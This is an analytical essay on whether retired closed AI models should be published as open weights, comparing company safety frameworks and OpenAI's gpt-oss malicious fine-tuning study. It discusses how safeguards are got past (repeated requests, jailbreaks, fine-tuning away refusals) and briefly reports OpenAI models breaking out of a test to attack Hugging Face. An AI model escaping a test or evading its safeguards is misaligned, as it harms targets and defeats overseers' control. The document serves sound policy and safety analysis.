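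A model can be above one of the two thresholds and below the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to start a pandemic, and that an open model raises each group's chance of causing one on the scale of COVID, with 30 million deaths, by 0.01 percentage points. The expected extra deaths are 10 × 0.0001 × 30 million, or 30,000 a year. If companies selling synthetic DNA then begin to screen their orders and customers properly, and this stops four in five of the groups, the expected extra deaths fall to 6,000 a year, although the model's capabilities haven't changed.

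Better defences are the only way time can make an old model safer to publish, whatever rival models can do. Greenblatt thinks much better DNA screening could remove most of the risk at the capability level he discusses, but not once models can help with advanced weapons research. A developer with a capability threshold would keep the model closed even if defences improved, whereas one with a risk threshold could reconsider, but only if it could estimate how many people might attempt an attack.

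### Tiers of access and a moving target

A limit can allow forms of access between a public download and none at all. *Beyond the Binary* (2025, reissued February 2026), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes granting openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Under this scheme most models could stay open. Models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, who would have to protect their copies against leaks, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

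For old models this is an attractive compromise. It would let scientists repeat experiments on retired models. It might also weaken Greenblatt's case for openness, since he says the benefits of openness would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access. But it would not help the GPT-4o petitioners, who wanted the model for company, and a single leaked copy would make the model public. Özcan and colleagues admit that such a system costs money to run, and a company may be reluctant to spend it on a model it no longer sells. They also leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, so their scheme describes what could happen when a model crosses a limit but does not set the limit itself.

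Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also criticise the comparison test in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, published in the newsletter Transformer. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. They say this approach "may seem sensible" but call it a moving target, which OpenAI set through its own internal framework without outside oversight. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. People have since posted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed.

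A fixed limit stops the standard from drifting as other companies release models, but a company can still choose a lenient limit, test for it badly or rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. An outside body could fix these problems, but it could do the same for a comparison test by choosing the comparison model and checking the results, so the case for independent oversight is strong under either test.

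### When someone else has already crossed the limit

The main objection to a fixed limit is that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already open. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Opus 4, which Anthropic placed under stricter safeguards because it might help someone build a CBRN weapon. DeepSeek's open model R1, after an update in May 2025, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. Özcan and colleagues caution that those benchmarks don't correspond to Anthropic's weapons tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if it was equally dangerous, a terrorist would have downloaded R1 instead, and Anthropic's safeguards would have inconvenienced only legitimate users.

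Mishcon de Reya extends the objection to the whole policy of keeping weights closed. It argues that the policy makes attacks harder for weaker attackers but does little against anyone able to train or steal a model, and that it may delay the long-term outcome without changing it. Keeping weights closed can also hamper defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, while the defenders were using commercial models that restricted the cyber abilities they needed.

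Extra time is valuable if people use it, so the broader version of the objection is weaker than it seems. The narrow version, about a model that really is redundant, is harder to answer.

Defenders of a fixed limit reply that it is worth having only if it holds when others breach it. Suppose ten companies each promise not to publish a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, unless someone else has published one. Once one company publishes such a model, the other nine are free to do the same. The least careful developer sets the standard for all of them, and each of the others can truthfully say that its own release made no difference. A company that wants to publish also has an incentive to accept thin evidence that a rival's model is equivalent. If the promise has no exception, nine of the ten models stay closed, and a government that wants to act against the tenth company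 can point to nine others that kept the promise.

The strength of this reply depends on whether other developers follow the example, and the evidence is not encouraging. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did not lead DeepSeek or Alibaba to present similar ones. Greenblatt also thinks that opposing early releases to set a precedent for later, more dangerous ones would mean big political fights for a doubtful and fairly small gain. The reply supports a law that binds every developer much better than it supports one company holding out alone. Amodei similarly says that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party on board. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest.

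A company that has already promised to respect a limit is in a different position, because other people may be relying on the promise. Greenblatt wants outsiders to press companies to keep such commitments, even though he thinks publication at this level might do more good than harm. He would accept a company weakening its limit if it first made a clear public case that was honest about the dangers, but he thinks it unlikely that any company would.

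## Safety rules that combine a fixed limit with a comparison

Companies that put a limit in writing often add an exception for what their rivals do. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, a document that names the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen took competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The researchers think this practice could erode safety standards.

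These companies make the comparison at different points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fixed a threshold and let a rival's release change the precautions they would take with a model above that threshold. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the comparison part of the threshold, so a rival's release can change whether a model counts as dangerous. This difference matters a lot for an old model, because rivals have had time to catch up with it.

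### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a High threshold and a Critical one above it. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat.

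OpenAI's "counterfactual" comparison is with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before modern AI systems. No new release can change that baseline, so a model that was High at launch is still High when its developer retires it. The cyber threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and has no baseline date.

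OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose.

A separate clause, headed "Marginal risk", goes further. It lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer produces a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The conditions are demanding:

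- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition could prevent OpenAI from using the clause to publish weights. Suppose the rival's dangerous model is open, with refusal training as its only safeguard. If OpenAI published an old model, that model would also have only its refusal training, so it would be about as well protected as the rival's but no better. Read literally, the clause would let OpenAI relax the filters on a closed service but not publish the weights. OpenAI may not have intended this, since the clause seems to be written mainly for closed services.

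Elsewhere, OpenAI's framework requires a new review of an already deployed model if the company changes the conditions of deployment so much that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI gives releasing the weights as an example. The review is required only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and testers should match their methods to the planned access, for instance by fine-tuning a model whose weights the company will release. If xAI had followed this rule, it would have had to ask what Grok 2 could do without its safeguards, regardless of how many newer models it had launched.

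The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company therefore decides for itself whether it has met the conditions of its exception. For major deployments, it promises to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. It is unclear whether the release of a retired model would count as major.

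### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats. It supplements the earlier framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called "the foundation" of its approach.

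On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because of the attack on Hugging Face and signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the old text no longer fitted the systems it was building. The update's two reported aims have little to do with rivals' releases. OpenAI wanted it to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment and to take better account of future models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

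Two weeks later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and said it was applying its April 2025 framework. In that framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the text before any of its models reached that level. It doesn't appear to have published an update by 18 November, when it described its precautions from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. So the framework's marginal-risk clause is probably still in force.

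### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's exception was looser than OpenAI's. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 2025, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was only "on track to imminently pass", one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

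In its clause, which Williams and colleagues quote in full, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause lacks two of OpenAI's commitments, to confirm the facts rigorously and to stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic had also widened the exception in October 2024. In 2023 it had reserved the exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent, and it would have acted only in consultation with governments. The broader wording was in force when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but version 3.0 replaced the whole policy in February 2026, so the old clause is no longer a guide to what Anthropic would do.

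Google DeepMind's exception, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), concerns security against theft of a model's weights. Google recommends a level of security for models with critical capabilities, but may adjust it if a model is not "meaningfully different" in capability from publicly available models with weaker security. Someone who stole such a model would gain little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

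Google may also adjust the level if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The wording doesn't require any action by a rival, so Google could publish a model it had found to have a dangerous capability even if nothing like it were available. This departs further from a fixed limit than OpenAI's clause does, and it resembles Greenblatt's attempt to weigh lives against benefits.

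In February 2025, Google said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still argued that some precautions do much less for society unless the whole industry takes them. Google's safety rules therefore include the redundancy objection to a fixed limit.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the threatening scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

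If two companies publish equally dangerous models, neither is critical under a literal reading of Meta's definition, because an attacker could carry out the same attack with the other. This is so even though the attack would be impossible if neither model existed. An old model can also stop being critical when somebody publishes a better one, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, and Meta may well read it less literally.

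OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. One criterion is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it in the same way with existing tools. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example date for those tools and excludes frontier AI from the comparison. Meta's comparison, by contrast, has no date, so its baseline moves whenever somebody releases a model.

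Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, is the most explicit about open models. The company considers what a model adds to currently available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". This comparison helps determine whether Microsoft treats the model as having a dangerous capability, and at what level. Microsoft also considers possible safeguards and conditions in society, so it could still rate an old model as dangerous after an equivalent became available.

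In the same month, Amazon set its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks at material uplift beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". The wording leaves unclear whether an open model counts as an existing tool. If it does, Amazon's baseline moves in the same way as Microsoft's. If Amazon means only search engines and similar tools, its rule is close to a fixed limit. Williams and colleagues think other models might count.

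### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Commitment 5 covers safety measures, and Commitment 6 covers security measures. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 appears to let a company assess security risks relative to open models, but it is less clear whether a company may do the same for safety risks.

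A comparison is easier to defend for security. If anyone can download an equally capable model, stealing this one achieves little, so expensive protection against theft is hard to justify. The argument is weaker for publication, because a thief may keep the model private, while publication gives it to everybody, including people who would never have looked for the alternative. Publication also removes most of the safety measures, and the Code's position on that is uncertain. A company might therefore be allowed to guard an old model less carefully without being allowed to publish it.

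Providers of open models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk must still meet the Code's other requirements. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they must evaluate the models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. Someone who modifies a model can become its provider, and take on a provider's duties, if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That could apply to a business that retrains an old model for a new purpose, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous user who removes a model's refusals.

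### A framework written for open models

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a proposed framework for other developers to adopt. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes some of its GLM models. Their framework combines the two tests differently from the company frameworks. A fixed limit determines whether a developer may publish a model, and a comparison with other models helps determine how much testing the developer does first.

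Tse and colleagues take their limits, called red lines, from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A red line describes an unacceptable outcome in a field such as cyberattacks or biological threats. If a model crosses one, it is in the red zone, and the developer suspends or postpones release until it re-evaluates the model. In the yellow zone, the developer can release the model in stages or only to vetted users. The developer can fully publish a model only in the green zone, where the risk must remain broadly acceptable even after someone maliciously fine-tunes the model. Tse and colleagues also think the thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's safeguards reduce some of the risk.

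Tse and colleagues would set a model's safety requirements by comparing it with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model at the same level would need standardised evaluation. For a model well below the frontier, they think a simplified evaluation is enough, with the community and industry governing themselves.

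That is a reasonable way to divide limited effort among new models, but it is risky for old ones. Suppose the best closed models crossed a red line in 2025 and have improved for two years since. One of those 2025 models would now be well below the frontier and receive only the simplified evaluation, although it could still do whatever put it over the line. This matters little if the developer tested the model thoroughly at launch and kept the results, but a developer that never tested it properly would be under the least pressure to do so just before publishing the weights. The model might also fall outside the framework, which formally covers only open models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the current frontier.

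Tse and colleagues also reduce this problem by asking developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the method of release changes, instead of relying on an earlier assessment. OpenAI has much the same rule, so under both, moving an old model from a closed service to open weights calls for reassessing its safety.

The red lines also work more like risk thresholds than absolute capability thresholds. Whether a model crosses one depends on its abilities, who might misuse it, where people would use it and how well society could withstand the harm. Better defences could therefore make the same model acceptable later. Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four considerations. They recommend a "holistic judgment" and expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model.

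They offer Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of cautious release. In August 2026 the company cited the model's potential for misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer with a two-year-old model could follow the same steps without rushing, because no competitor is racing to release a model that old.

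### The rules side by side

| Rule | Threshold | Baseline | Who decides | What must be disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cyber, or AI self-improvement | Tools of 2021 for High biological and chemical ability; rivals' models when judging safeguards | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with board oversight | Tests and reasons for major deployments; any lowering of safeguards because of a rival |
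| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (since replaced) | The policy's capability thresholds | A rival that has crossed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | If it lowers safeguards, the overall level of AI risk, including its own |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Critical capabilities | Publicly available models with weaker security | Google | Nothing in the clause on adjusting security |
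| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe that would not occur without this model | A world with everything except this model | Meta | Nothing in the definition |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tracked capabilities, rated by level | Current tools and information, including open models | Microsoft | Nothing in the clause on uplift |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Material uplift for weapons or cyberattacks | Public research and existing tools | Amazon | Nothing in the thresholds |
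| EU Code, 2025 | Systemic risk | Open models for security measures; unclear for safety measures | The provider, in the first instance | A public summary of its safety framework; serious incidents |
| Tse and colleagues, November 2026 | Red lines, set lower for open models | The closed frontier, for the amount of testing | The developer | Model card, technical report and evaluation data, as a recommendation |

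Most of the company entries describe the texts that Williams and colleagues analysed in October 2025, and companies revise these documents often. Meta also has an Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2, which Tse and colleagues cite, so the "uniquely enable" definition may be out of date. Anyone relying on one of these clauses should check the current version.

Under every company's rule, the company that wants to release a model also judges whether that model is dangerous and whether a rival's model is equivalent. OpenAI has promised to share information, which gives outsiders at least something to check.

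### One old model under two rules

Suppose a company has a retired closed model called Heron. It asks novices to attempt a set of laboratory tasks that stand in for making a known pathogen. With the tools of 2021 they complete 10% of the tasks, and with Heron they complete 30%. The company decides that this is meaningful help. Meanwhile, another developer has published Kite, an open model with which similar novices complete 40%. All these numbers are invented. Heron's uplift depends on the comparison:

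- against the tools of 2021: 30% − 10% = 20 percentage points
- against Kite: 30% − 40% = −10 percentage points

Under Meta's February 2025 definition, Heron would be critical only if an attack would not occur without it. An attacker could do better by downloading Kite, so Heron is not critical. Meta also weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release one below the critical threshold. Heron's value to researchers would count in its favour, and the company could publish it.

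Under OpenAI's framework, publishing the weights is a significant change in deployment and triggers a new review. Heron still counts as High, because Kite does not change the 2021 baseline. The company must therefore show that Heron's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Once the weights are public, the only safeguard left is refusal training, which people can remove.

The company could then turn to the marginal-risk clause. It can download Kite and test it, so confirming that Kite is dangerous is easier than it would be if Kite were closed. The company might reasonably conclude that Heron would add little to the overall risk, and it could announce its decision. It would still have to keep Heron better protected than Kite. It could try to make Heron's safeguards harder to remove, perhaps by erasing the model's knowledge of pathogens, but such methods have a poor record. Tse and colleagues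 cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated state-of-the-art techniques. Unless the company can do much better, OpenAI's rule forbids publication while Meta's permits it.

If Kite did not exist, Meta's test would probably forbid publication too, because an attack might then depend on Heron. The verdicts might also match if Kite were much harder to run than Heron. Meta's verdict depends on what else attackers could realistically use, while under OpenAI's rule those alternatives affect only the safeguards.

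## Which baseline applies: the best open model, a guarded closed service or a world without AI

A developer who defends releasing an old model by pointing to what is already available could mean at least four things. People might be able to do the harmful task with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software, with an open model that another company has published, or with a closed service whose safeguards they get past. The developer might also mean a closed model with no safeguards, which hardly anyone outside the company that made it can use. The same model can be judged safe to release against one of these baselines and unsafe against another.

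Developers sometimes treat separate baselines as one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's chemical knowledge as comparable to that of other open models and at the level of general, publicly available science. These baselines are equivalent only while other open models stay at the level of public science. If a rival released an open model with real expertise in chemical weapons, a new model could match it and still be far above public science.

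*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper finds that AI developers' safety policies are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. The main argument for a pre-AI baseline is the worry that small increases in risk add up. A developer who prefers a post-AI baseline still has to decide whether to count a closed model that people can use but that refuses most dangerous requests.

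### One old model against four baselines

A tool's help with a particular harmful task can be scored from 0, for no help, to 1, for doing everything the misuser needs. In an invented example, ordinary tools score 0.1, the best open model scores 0.5, and the best closed model would score 0.8 without safeguards. Its safeguards let through a fifth of harmful requests, so a misuser who asks once can expect an average of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from the guarded service, assuming a refusal gives no help. Another developer wants to release an older model openly, and that model scores 0.6.

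| What the misuser would otherwise use | Usefulness | What opening the older model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The closed service with its safeguards | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| The best open model | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The closed model without safeguards | 0.8 | Nothing |

The last entry is nothing, and not minus 0.2, because a misuser who already had the stronger model would simply ignore the release.

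All four subtractions are correct, but they describe people in different situations. Someone who can download the best open model isn't going to fall back on a search engine, so the release takes that person from 0.5 to 0.6 and no further. In general:

added usefulness = usefulness of the released model − usefulness of the best option the misuser could otherwise obtain

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the result is zero. In the example, the misuser can obtain ordinary tools, the guarded service and the best open model. The open model is the best of these, so the release adds 0.1. The closed model without safeguards doesn't count unless the misuser can steal its weights or works for the company that has them.

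A misuser's best option can also be to combine several tools. They could ask the closed service first and turn to the best open model after a refusal, which is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. With the older model as the fallback, the same plan is worth 0.64, so the release adds 0.08. That is close enough to 0.1 that the simpler calculation is good enough. Neither number measures harm, because an increase of 0.1 could be trivial or could be what first allows a novice to produce a working virus.

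### What happens when safeguards leak

Suppose the safeguards let through nine tenths of harmful requests instead of a fifth. The guarded service is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than either open model, so opening the older one adds nothing. The service overtakes the best open model once its safeguards let through more than 62.5% of requests, and the older model once they let through more than 75%. Whether opening one company's older model adds anything can therefore depend on how well another company's safeguards work.

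The average for a single request understates what a guarded service is worth to misusers who can try again. If each attempt independently has a one-in-five chance of success, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The guarded service is then worth 0.39 with three attempts, 0.54 with five and 0.63 with seven. A patient misuser would therefore need five attempts to do better than with the best open model, and after seven would no longer need the older model.

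Real attempts are seldom independent, since a filter that blocks a request today will probably block the same request tomorrow. But some refusals seem close to random. In AISI's tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, and trying again was enough to get past the refusal, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

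Monitoring and account bans make repeated attempts less useful. Suppose the developer permanently bans half of the misusers after each refusal. Each attempt then has a 0.2 chance of success and a 0.4 chance of leading to another attempt. The chance of ever succeeding is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or one third, and the service is worth about 0.27 however patient the misuser is. People can open new accounts, which would raise the true figure, but those who expect the developer to notice may never ask, which would lower it.

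The baseline for a guarded closed service should include bans and monitoring as well as filters. A test that counts only refusals will make the service look more useful for misuse than it is.

A test that uses single questions to represent a long project will also overstate how much the service helps a misuser. Suppose a task requires useful answers to ten separate requests, each with a 90% chance of getting through, and the misuser cannot retry. All ten get through only about 35% of the time, so the service is worth 0.28 instead of 0.72. A developer would like to know how many misusers complete the whole task before the service stops them, and a refusal rate per request is a rough substitute for that.

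### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with both open and closed alternatives before releasing them, and published the study on 5 August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of estimating an open model's dangers from how often it refuses unsafe requests, because a determined attacker can change the published model. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and tested the result. They did not publish the modified weights.

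They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far below the High threshold and that modest extra training would not raise it to that level.

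The open baseline in biology consisted of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Tests of Perplexity's Deep Research, which apparently runs on R1, gave an estimate of what web browsing would add to an open model. The closed baseline was OpenAI's o3. In biology this was a helpful-only version, which served as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from the closed service by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so the comparison also served as a rough check against a fixed limit.

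The biology tests were mostly harmless substitutes for difficult steps in making a weapon. The fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with the other models as follows.

| Test | Against helpful-only o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (know-how that is hard to find in print) | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
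| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat) | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (diagnosing failed experiments) | Worse | Significantly better |

The Gryphon test shows why the researchers distrusted refusal rates. The published gpt-oss scores about zero because it refuses to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%. On ProtocolQA, even the fine-tuned model scored below the experts' 54%.

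The TroubleshootingBench result counts against the claim that gpt-oss added nothing. Specialists with doctorates wrote the questions from protocols they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online. Both the fine-tuned gpt-oss and the original beat the open competitors by a statistically significant margin. This was one test out of four, with 52 questions, but it comes closer than the others to measuring the practical knowledge that a novice lacks.

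The nonprofit SecureBio helped run four further biology tests, on which the fine-tuned models scored, on average, about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues also checked whether removing biology material from the training data had hidden some ability. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but a version of its closed o4-mini model without refusals, trained without that reduction, did no better on the biology tests. The researchers took this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much quickly by restoring the missing material.

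They concluded that gpt-oss posed a "minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models" in biology and might add a small amount of new capability.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning achieved very little. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, and tested it on separate professional-level challenges. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools or stopping too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

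The researchers also estimated what an attacker could achieve by repeating attempts. Their formula allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller α means each extra attempt contributes less. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. That might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code on its own machines, but hundreds of failures on somebody's live network would probably attract attention. Under the same formula with an α of 0.5, the misuser in the invented example would need 20 attempts with the guarded service, rather than five, to do better than with the best open model.

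OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the evaluations at least one existing open model, without fine-tuning, scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

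The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged the model against both a fixed limit and other models. The comparison alone would have left the decision open to question, because the researchers thought the model might add a little risk. OpenAI could accept that more easily because the model was also below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, in case a series of small increases leads to a dangerous level.

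The research organisation METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. METR (2025) describes the scope as intentionally narrow: OpenAI would consider only changes that its staff could make within 14 business days, using data they could obtain.

### Weaknesses in the gpt-oss comparisons

OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss and trained it to browse, but they did not fine-tune the three open models they compared it with. As an invented example, suppose fine-tuning adds ten points to any such model's score. If gpt-oss rises from 50 to 60 while a rival stays at 48, the measured gap is 12 points. If an attacker fine-tuned both, the rival would score 58 and the gap would be only 2 points.

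This bias works against OpenAI's conclusion, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous beside its rivals than it was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the bias and think most differences in the set-up favoured their own model. The study therefore also underestimates what attackers could already do with R1 or Kimi K2. The reverse error would be much more worrying, because a developer could make its release look redundant by testing its own model as published and a rival's after thorough fine-tuning.

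Random error is harder to dismiss, because some of the margins of error were several percentage points wide, about as large as the differences that mattered. Two models that look comparable may therefore differ by an amount the test was too imprecise to detect.

The helpful-only baseline assumes that closed safeguards fail completely, so in the invented example it values the guarded service at 0.8, when a single request is worth 0.16. A company that used this baseline alone could publish any model it was still selling, because the model would be compared with itself. It would add 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, even though the misuser's best option had risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

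OpenAI avoided that mistake with gpt-oss by also comparing the model with open alternatives. But the mistake is most tempting with old models, because their owners can truthfully say that millions of people have already used them and that some got past the refusals.

In cybersecurity, the researchers used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time, so its refusals made little difference on those exercises. A hosted service might respond very differently to an attack on a real hospital, and it would still have monitoring and bans. The larger gap is that the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, and not with R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, so the study cannot show how much gpt-oss added to the cyber tools that attackers could already download. OpenAI's case on cybersecurity depends on gpt-oss's low ability.

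A later test shows how far apart an open baseline and an unguarded closed one can be. In July 2026, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks from ExploitBench. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running commands of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A hypothetical retired closed model with eight successes would add nothing compared with the unguarded closed models, but it would give attackers something new compared with Kimi K3.

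An open baseline also goes out of date quickly. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so that part of the gpt-oss study compared the model with R1 alone. A year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to American frontier models at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company considering releasing an old model now would have to repeat the comparison with the models people can download, because newer alternatives that a 2025 study didn't cover might make the old model redundant.

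### GLM-5.2 and models of similar ability

The safety nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on cyber and biology tasks. That roughly agrees with AISI, which found a lag of four to seven months in its cyber tests.

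In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Someone who simply asked for dangerous help would have got nearly all of GLM-5.2's ability but very little of Opus 4.7's. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

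The evaluation is limited because an unfinished benchmark can't show exactly how capable Opus 4.7 is, and because someone trying to misuse the model would probably respond to a refusal with a cleverer method than repeating the request. Safeguards on closed models generally stop many attempts but not every skilled and persistent attacker, and their strength varies a lot between developers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, finished its own assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It rated the model's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's and its cyber ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's. CAISI was less critical of the safeguards than SaferAI, calling them mixed. GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models, but it seemed harder to jailbreak than other open Chinese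 models. CAISI notes that people who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards, so the difference between the two evaluations matters mainly to users of Z.ai's hosted service.

If Anthropic one day released the weights of Opus 4.7, the model would move from the closed, safer side of SaferAI's comparison to the open side. Its long record of refusals as a closed service would matter little. Misusers would gain whatever Opus 4.7 could do that the best open model at the time could not, which might be nothing if the open model were equally capable on the harmful tasks.

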